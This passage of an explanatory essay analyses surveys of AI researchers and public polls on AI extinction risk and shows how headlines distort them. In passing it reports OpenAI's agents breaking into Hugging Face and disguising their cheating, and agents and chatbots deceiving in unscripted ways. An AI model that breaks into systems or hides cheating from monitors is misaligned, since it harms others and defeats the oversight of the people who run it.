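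Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Researchers rated possible problems over the next thirty years. 83% said AI that spreads false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher who is concerned about both but can name only one will often choose false information, so the 3% and the 46% can both be right.

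### Surveys that ask for a probability

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results for it. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

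| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10% | 41% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, with three wordings combined |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of answers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. The real answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, and the high ones pulled up the mean. IFLScience reported the real median, 5%, as the mean, which made researchers look less divided than they were.

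The mean rose by only about two percentage points between the two surveys, so it would also be misleading to report that researchers' fear doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. One of the three wordings of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023.

The phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers outcomes that people survive. A respondent who expected people to live under the permanent control of machines would have counted that in their answer, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

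Many of these researchers are optimists. In 2023, 68% thought that if AI became better than humans at every task, good outcomes would be more likely than bad ones. The UCL team found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks. Someone who thinks AI will probably be good for the world can still think it has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster. Among the 2023 optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

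These probabilities also don't show that researchers agree about policy. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. They agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

### Objections to the numbers

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually worried. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a researcher who had not replied to the 2023 invitation guessed that such surveys attract junior people and people who want to be heard.

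Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about the subject.

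This is good evidence against the claim that activists produced the 2023 median, though it can't show that the people who ignored the email would have answered the same way. It also shows that many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered.

The UCL survey has a bigger problem with non-response than the AI Impacts survey. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed answers from only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Grace points this out, and also that the team left out a fifth of the completed surveys. She has an interest in defending her own survey, but the published numbers support her on both points. Anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts results because too few people replied has the same reason to doubt the UCL survey's 3% figure.

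A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to calculate such a probability. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

The forecasts of when AI will arrive support this objection. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the previous survey. Answers about extinction changed less with the wording, but they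 are still guesses.

Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable. She defends asking for them because people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which could have reassured the public if it had been true. The surveys refute that assumption and are good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but they don't reliably indicate whether the real chance is 1%, 10% or 40%.

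*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts survey question. Their answers can't count as independent confirmation of the survey results, because the models learned from human writing, which includes many articles about these surveys.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025) investigated the reasons for the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, the technique behind today's AI, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

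They tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that would be hard to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence". This term refers to the second step of the usual argument for extinction risk, that systems with very different aims would pursue the same instrumental goals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in his summary that only 21% "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that at least 37% had. Respondents were also asked about the broader problem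 of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, known as the AI alignment problem. A third had never heard of it or knew only the name.

People who knew the terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. He may be right, but being worried could also lead people to read about the subject. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest, so they could account for part of the pattern. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts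 for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and some of their answers contradicted each other. One respondent said it was the belief that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans. Another said it was the belief that people can turn AIs off if they behave badly. A third said the biggest danger was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. A journalist who asked only one of these experts what the public gets wrong would have reported one side of the debate as fact.

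### Who is an expert on AGI risk

Both large surveys selected people by what they had published on AI. This is a sensible way to find people who understand AI, but they may not have studied AGI risk. Someone who trains software to find tumours in X-rays may know a great deal about how models learn and fail, but have no reason to read about instrumental goals. Field quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who compares AI researchers to software developers, most of whom are not cybersecurity experts.

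Matt Shumer is an expert on his own coding tools but not on other people's jobs, and professors' expertise has similar limits. A machine learning researcher can say with authority whether a current model makes plans or how developers might monitor it. But the same researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on guesses about future technology and how companies and governments will act.

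AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the work because they already found those arguments convincing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the existential risk field gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, well above the 10% given by AI researchers in general.

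Staff at the leading AI companies see the newest models first. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably included too few of them, because their companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it uses to find participants. Their jobs also give employees reasons to present AI as powerful or safe. In a series of interviews with them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

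Researchers can also exaggerate within their own field. Altmeyer and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper that went viral for claiming that language models had learned literal maps of the world. They fed distorted coordinates, mixed with random numbers, into a small untrained network and could still recover a rough map from it. Finding a map inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model understands geography. The claims in a later version of the paper were more careful.

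Nobody has a record of correct predictions about human extinction, so no group's percentage should be accepted on trust. The public learns more from experts' reasons, such as why monitoring would or would not catch a dangerous system, than from a figure like "10%", because other people can check the reasons.

### How reports turn a divided field into one voice

Experts' public statements can shape how people see AI. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that posts about the risk of AI were mostly about existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. They concluded that experts' public statements, rather than actual disasters, had driven this.

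In late 2014, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave widely reported warnings about AI, though neither was an AI researcher. The study covers one website and ends eight years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so actual harm may play a larger part now.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes both men accurately. But its opening summary says Anthropic's safety researchers estimated a chance of more than 10% "this decade". This attributes one researcher's estimate to a group and shortens his ten-year period, which runs until 2036, by about six years.

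Deadlines matter when comparing other estimates too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, at about 50%. A year later he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". These figures don't necessarily show that he had become much less worried, because someone could consistently give 10% for the next ten years and 50% for all time. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", a caveat that headlines quoting a percentage are likely to leave out.

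Hinton's remarks appear in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The article reports that the five disagree about the odds, but all had publicly warned about the danger. An editor could as easily have found five experts who think the danger is remote. Yann LeCun, whose work helped make today's AI possible, puts the probability at 0%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it at almost 100%.

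The interviews in which Phuong appeared have the same limitation. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. The interviews are therefore evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

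Surveys can mislead in the same way when a headline uses only one of their results. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A newspaper could have reported only that most AI experts think their field should worry about catastrophe, or only that four in ten think people exaggerate the danger.

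In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, compared with 29% who expected it to be bad. Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, appears to describe the same poll, but its headline does not indicate that optimists outnumbered pessimists. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, each percentage could easily be off by ten points.

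## What polls show the public believes about AI risk

At the start of June 2026, 27% of American voters told one pollster that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In late September, 73% of American adults told another that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Public opinion may have shifted over the summer, but these figures almost certainly overstate the change because the two questions were different, as they were in the surveys of AI researchers.

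### Four polls and their questions

The 27% comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) by The Argument, an American magazine that also asked voters which issues mattered most to them. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about concern rather than likelihood. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the size and dates of its sample.

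In mid-September the research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico and had people rate the risk from AI on a scale from no risk to near-certain destruction. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked people an open question: which three events did they think were most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years? It then counted everyone who listed AI.

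| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it is likely |
| The Argument | The same voters | Their top two political issues | 6% named AI |
| Politico and Public First | 2,064 US adults online, 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
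| Quinnipiac | 1,202 US adults, 24 to 27 September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 300 US adults on Prolific, latest of four surveys | The three likeliest causes of human extinction | 24% listed AI |

The poll results are more consistent than the headlines suggest. In the Politico poll, 17% thought destruction almost certain, and 37% saw at least a significant risk. The Argument's 27% falls between these figures, as expected if only some of the people who see a "significant" risk would also call extinction likely. Including people who see a moderate risk raises Politico's 37% to 63%.

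People more readily say they are concerned about an outcome than that they expect it. A parent can be very concerned about a rash that is almost certainly harmless, because in rare cases it is a sign of serious illness. Quinnipiac also asked about something that future AI "could potentially" do, so people could say they were concerned without thinking it probable.

Words like "moderate" are also hard to compare with researchers' estimates. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%. Someone who agreed could reasonably call that risk moderate or significant, and would then be among the 63%. Most of that group may therefore be no more pessimistic than the median researcher.

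The open question gives the lowest figure on extinction because people have to think of AI unprompted, and because AI competes with other dangers. Someone who has read a lot about AI might still list nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change instead. A reader raised this objection when the Existential Risk Observatory published its results on the forum LessWrong. The author accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference.

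The Observatory did not rely on a closed question because when it asked people directly for a probability of extinction, many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. This suggests that some people who tick "moderate risk" in other polls also had no opinion until they were asked.

Poll questions can also suggest specific dangers to respondents. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, and 63% said yes (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Anyone who answered no had to reject the possibility of dangerous use altogether, so it is surprising that the figure was not higher. The result does not show how many people would have thought of weapons or blackmail unprompted.

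### From answers to headlines

Politico summarized its result as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". This is a defensible way to combine three answers, but it hides the difference between people who see a moderate risk and people who think humanity's destruction is almost certain. Common Dreams quoted the sentence but changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Landymore (2026) went further with the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The question was about the size of a risk, and people can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling terrified.

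The poll covered six countries. Romanian news site Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic over artificial intelligence is spreading globally") reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted to suspend AI development, but in its own figures, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. The poll also measured opinion only once, so it cannot show that panic is spreading.

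The Argument's headline was also exaggerated. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, which doesn't mean they didn't care. People usually choose issues they want the government to deal with now, so a voter who struggles to pay rent can care about extinction and still put housing and prices first.

In The Argument's poll, expecting human extinction seems to make very little difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading political issue. 27% of voters think extinction is likely, and 25% think so but don't put AI in their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who think so and do. Since 6% of all voters put AI in their top two, the other 4% must be people who do not think extinction likely. So about 7% of the voters who expect extinction prioritise AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, though rounding makes these numbers rough.

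Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their lives. This is plausible and would also explain why voters oppose bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where he says AI is already most present. Alternatively, many people who say "likely" may not have thought about what it would mean if they were right.

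AI ranks much higher when pollsters ask about future concerns. Public First also polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Asking about the next five years prompts people to consider future problems rather than the existing ones that come to mind when they are asked about political issues. Respondents who chose "AI development" could also as easily have been worried about lost jobs as about extinction.

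### Changes over time

In May 2023, 61% of Americans told the pollster Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). This figure can't be soundly compared with the Politico, Quinnipiac or The Argument results, because measuring a trend requires asking similar people the same question. Comparing it with Politico's 63% would suggest that opinion hardly changed in three years, while Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest a clear rise in fear and The Argument's 27% a steep fall.

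The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated its question, and the share of people listing AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 people in each survey, chance could easily explain the increase from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%.

The increase is therefore probably real among people who use Prolific, but the 24% may be too high for the country as a whole. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, Prolific users were more than twice as likely as other Americans to have talked with a robot or AI. The author also calls the method rough and says some people contradicted themselves or did not take all the questions seriously.

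Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), showed that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share had barely changed by Quinnipiac's September poll, at 53%, although in the meantime OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and several people at AI companies had warned of extinction. People may have thought those events had little to do with their daily lives.

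Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favorable this year after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults. This does not conflict with the steady rise in the Observatory's figures, because a person can start to like chatbots and start to see AI as a possible cause of extinction in the same year.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could have read about the same incidents, so the evidence alone does not explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump had called the extinction risk a hoax days before the 2026 poll, and people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from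 politicians they trust. But the divide is not complete, since 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Democratic voters in the Politico poll thought destruction almost certain.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has a better way to track such changes. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asked about 1,300 American adults the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July, using a panel chosen at random rather than from volunteers. The latest interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, so a third round could help show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

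### Whether people fear a machine or its user

These questions do not show what people imagine when they think of AI destroying humanity. They may picture the Terminator, a terrorist with a chatbot, or a system like the one in Carlsmith's argument.

When Quinnipiac asked people which of two risks concerned them more, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

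The question was about which danger concerned people *more*, so people who feared both still had to pick one. News reports could easily misstate the result as only a third of Americans fearing AI acting by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) treats the two fears separately. In its mid-September poll of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Misuse was the more common concern in both polls.

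Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival were presumably thinking of people misusing AI to carry out an attack. At most 33% of Americans were concerned about survival and also chose autonomous agents as the greater danger, so at least 40% were concerned about survival but did not choose agents. A headline that presents the 73% as afraid of rogue AI would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

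It is reasonable to worry more about misuse, since criminals already use AI. But it would be a misconception to think that misuse is the only danger, because an AI system could do harm even in well-meaning hands. The CBS result suggests that most Americans do not hold this misconception.

Neither poll mentioned robots. Some of the 33% may have pictured robots, while others may have been thinking of the software agents that attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The Existential Risk Observatory cannot separate these two groups either, because it counts the answer "robots" as AI, so a person who wrote "robot uprising" after watching *The Terminator* would count as aware of the risk from AI.

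The best evidence that people connect AI with robots is still the British survey by Cave and colleagues, in which a quarter of those who described AI mentioned robots. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and it asked people to describe AI, not a catastrophe. A pollster could settle whether worried people have robots in mind by asking them to explain in their own words how AI might end humanity, as Young and Carpenter did with opinions on autonomous weapons.

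### Jobs, privacy and the economy

Everyday fears about AI have less to do with films. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. More voters also thought AI hurt than helped American job creation (56% to 21%) and the national economy (42% to 27%).

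People are much less worried about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed Americans in the March Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, though that was up from 21% a year before. The same gap appears in other countries. According to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, between 45% and 66% of people in each country surveyed expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers worried about their current job.

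These answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, a worker could correctly expect fewer jobs overall and also expect to keep hers. But it is unlikely that everyone who feels safe is right. People may also find it easier to imagine AI replacing a stranger than replacing them, because they know the awkward parts of their own work but not of the stranger's.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which 57% of the British public expected widespread unemployment and one in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest. Neither outcome requires AGI or a system with goals of its own.

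Everyday fears could still affect answers about extinction. In the CBS poll, people worried about jobs tended to be more pessimistic about AI in other ways. In March, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI in general, and in September 38% said they were very concerned about human survival, though the match may be a coincidence. Someone who dislikes AI because they lost a contract or live near a noisy data centre may answer "very concerned" to almost any question about it, and a pollster who asks only about extinction would record that dislike as fear of extinction.

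### Opinion outside the United States

The Politico poll found similar levels of concern in all six countries. According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Irtafax, 2026), 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, while between 22% and 33% in each country considered the risk very low or non-existent. On average, 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, compared with 17% in the United States. The article also notes that these figures measure public fears and are not a scientific estimate of the risk. Many of the English-language reports would have been better with this warning.

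In France, 62% saw at least a moderate risk, almost the same as in the United States. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* also reports that 49% of French people believed AI lab staff who warn of extinction were sincere, while 25% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy to make the products look powerful. The share who suspected marketing was 34% among people aged 25 to 34.

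Views on AI's present effects differ more between countries. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people gave a neutral answer about AI's merits or said they did not know.

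The French therefore seem to be about as worried as Americans about the destruction of humanity, even though continental Europeans are less critical of AI today. Some may have real concerns about the future but no complaint about current products. Others may have had no firm opinion and picked "moderate risk" because it was in the middle of the scale. More than a quarter of French respondents chose that answer, and the majority depends on counting them.

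The options a poll offers can also change how radical a country looks. In the Politico poll, 51% of British adults supported a pause in AI development. In a poll by Opinium later that month, only 37% did, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. But Opinium also offered the option of stopping development altogether, which 18% chose. Its two groups add up to 55%, fairly close to the 51% in the Politico poll.

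Trust in governments to regulate AI varies too. In a 25-country study by the Pew Research Center, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. People who don't trust regulators have an extra reason to worry about AI, whatever they think of the technology.

Most of this evidence is from rich Western countries. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concentrates on North America and Europe and cautions against generalising from them. Surveys of six countries where people have seen much the same films and news stories can't show what the world as a whole thinks of AI risk.

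### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed adults about what happens when they ask ChatGPT a question. Forty-five percent said it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. At most about a third chose the correct answer, that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned.

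The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. A person who has watched ChatGPT list its sources might reasonably say that it looks things up. The script answer is still wrong, because nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. This is why the replies can surprise the company that built the model.

These beliefs could falsely reassure people. Someone who thinks a chatbot only reads from a script might conclude that developers can prevent bad behaviour by deleting the bad lines, and that a system can never pursue a goal nobody wrote down. But the coin-collecting agent and the Facebook chatbots that learned to feign interest in worthless items both behaved in ways that nobody had scripted. The same belief could also make people more afraid, because someone who thinks every reply is prewritten might read a threat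 from a chatbot as a threat from the company.

Searchlight's result does not show which of these effects is more common. The nearest evidence is the March poll in which Quinnipiac asked 1,397 people how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about it.

| How much people said they knew about AI | Share of adults | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
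| A great deal | 14% | 50% | 29% | 79% |
| A good amount | 31% | 39% | 44% | 83% |
| Just some | 34% | 35% | 48% | 83% |
| Hardly anything | 19% | 31% | 39% | 70% |

People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, which counts against the idea that strong concern comes mainly from people who feel ignorant about it. But the total share who were concerned hardly differed among people who said they knew at least something, so greater self-reported knowledge seems to go with more intense worry rather than more widespread worry. However, 10% of those who claimed to know a great deal were not concerned at all, compared with 5% of those who knew "a good amount" and 15% of those who knew hardly anything.

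Politics might explain part of the pattern, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans both to say they knew a great deal about AI (15% to 9%) and to be very concerned (49% to 28%). Age does not explain it, because most generations were about equally concerned even though young people claimed to know much more about AI than old people did.

The larger problem is that Quinnipiac measured how much people *thought* they knew. Someone who has watched many alarming videos may claim to know a great deal, and the students who watched *Robot and Frank* felt better informed afterward, although the film's robot is fictional. Field found that experts who knew the terms used in safety research were more worried than those who did not, but all his respondents had experience with machine learning. To learn whether the public worries less once they understand chatbots, a pollster would have to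 ask the same people a factual question like Searchlight's and a question about extinction.

### Where experts and the public differ

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences, between August and October. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

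The public may be more worried than the experts because its jobs are more at risk, rather than because it knows less. The experts surely know more about how models work, but no one has special knowledge of the job market in 2044, and a person who designs neural networks for a living is less likely than a call centre worker to lose a job to one. Both groups may be answering accurately about their own lives. More than half of each group also wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, so the experts had reservations too.

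Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, examined where the gap between public and expert views comes from. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do or cause, in areas from healthcare to warfare. Both groups rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

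The researchers then estimated how much the risk and benefit ratings each contributed to the overall judgement. Risk counted about half as much as benefit among the public, and about a third as much among the experts.

Some of the gap would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. An expert and a patient could give a diagnostic tool the same scores for risk and benefit, and the patient could still like it less. It would be wrong to call that difference a misconception. Benefit counted for more than risk among the public as well, which is a little surprising given how negative most poll results are.

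The scenarios covered AI as a whole, so this gap is weak evidence of how the two groups differ on extinction. Their views on that seem closer. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The clearest disagreement is between the median researcher and the 17% who think destruction is almost certain.

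The public and researchers also differ on what to do. In September 2026, 30% of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said companies should slow down. Only 34% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly. However, that survey asked what would make researchers optimistic, not what companies should do. The researchers also answered in December 2024, before the events of 2026, and their answers might be different now.

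### Why concern is not a measure of understanding

Suppose four people answer Quinnipiac's question about human survival. Anna is very concerned because she expects computers to become conscious and take revenge. Bilal is very concerned because he has read how OpenAI's agents disguised their cheating, and he doubts that monitoring will work on more capable systems. Carol is not concerned because she thinks chatbots give scripted answers. David is not concerned because he has studied the same incident and thinks ordinary security would have stopped it.

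The poll would group Anna with Bilal and Carol with David, even though Anna and Carol both hold misconceptions, while Bilal and David disagree about something researchers also disagree about. If a campaign persuaded Carol that computers will soon wake up and take revenge, concern would rise but nobody would understand the subject better. Concern would fall if Anna learned that her fear was unfounded and stopped worrying altogether, but she would then be mistaken in a different way.

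Almost one in four British adults told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, and most of them had only cut down. This makes some sense as a boycott, because AI companies need customers, but very little sense as self-protection, because avoiding chatbots would not make anyone safer from the kind of catastrophe the warnings describe. LBC does not report which reason people had in mind, and people often describe their habits to pollsters inaccurately.

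Pollsters could distinguish Anna from Bilal with one more question, asking whether an AI system would have to become conscious before it could be dangerous, or whether it could do something its developers had not intended. Dreksler and colleagues asked a similar question, whether subjective experience would make AI more dangerous, but they did not ask whether AI could be dangerous without it. That is the question people who learned about AI from Skynet are most likely to get wrong.

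## What happens when people hear the arguments

Polls record what people think after years of films, headlines and conversations. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University answered the same questions before and after hearing the argument for extinction risk from one of its best-known advocates.

### An evening at Harvard

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped evaluate his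 own talk.

Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' question about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. They also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| Answers from the 89 people who took both surveys | Before | After |
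|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Chose 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The paper's summary gives the medians as 50% and 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and six chose a lower one. The median rose by 20 points because it could only move by a whole range.

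Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Two people are too few to show that the talk made experts less worried.

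Newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience feel surer even if the argument is wrong, and the Harvard participants didn't have to explain the argument or answer any factual questions about AI.

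### What the Harvard figures cannot show

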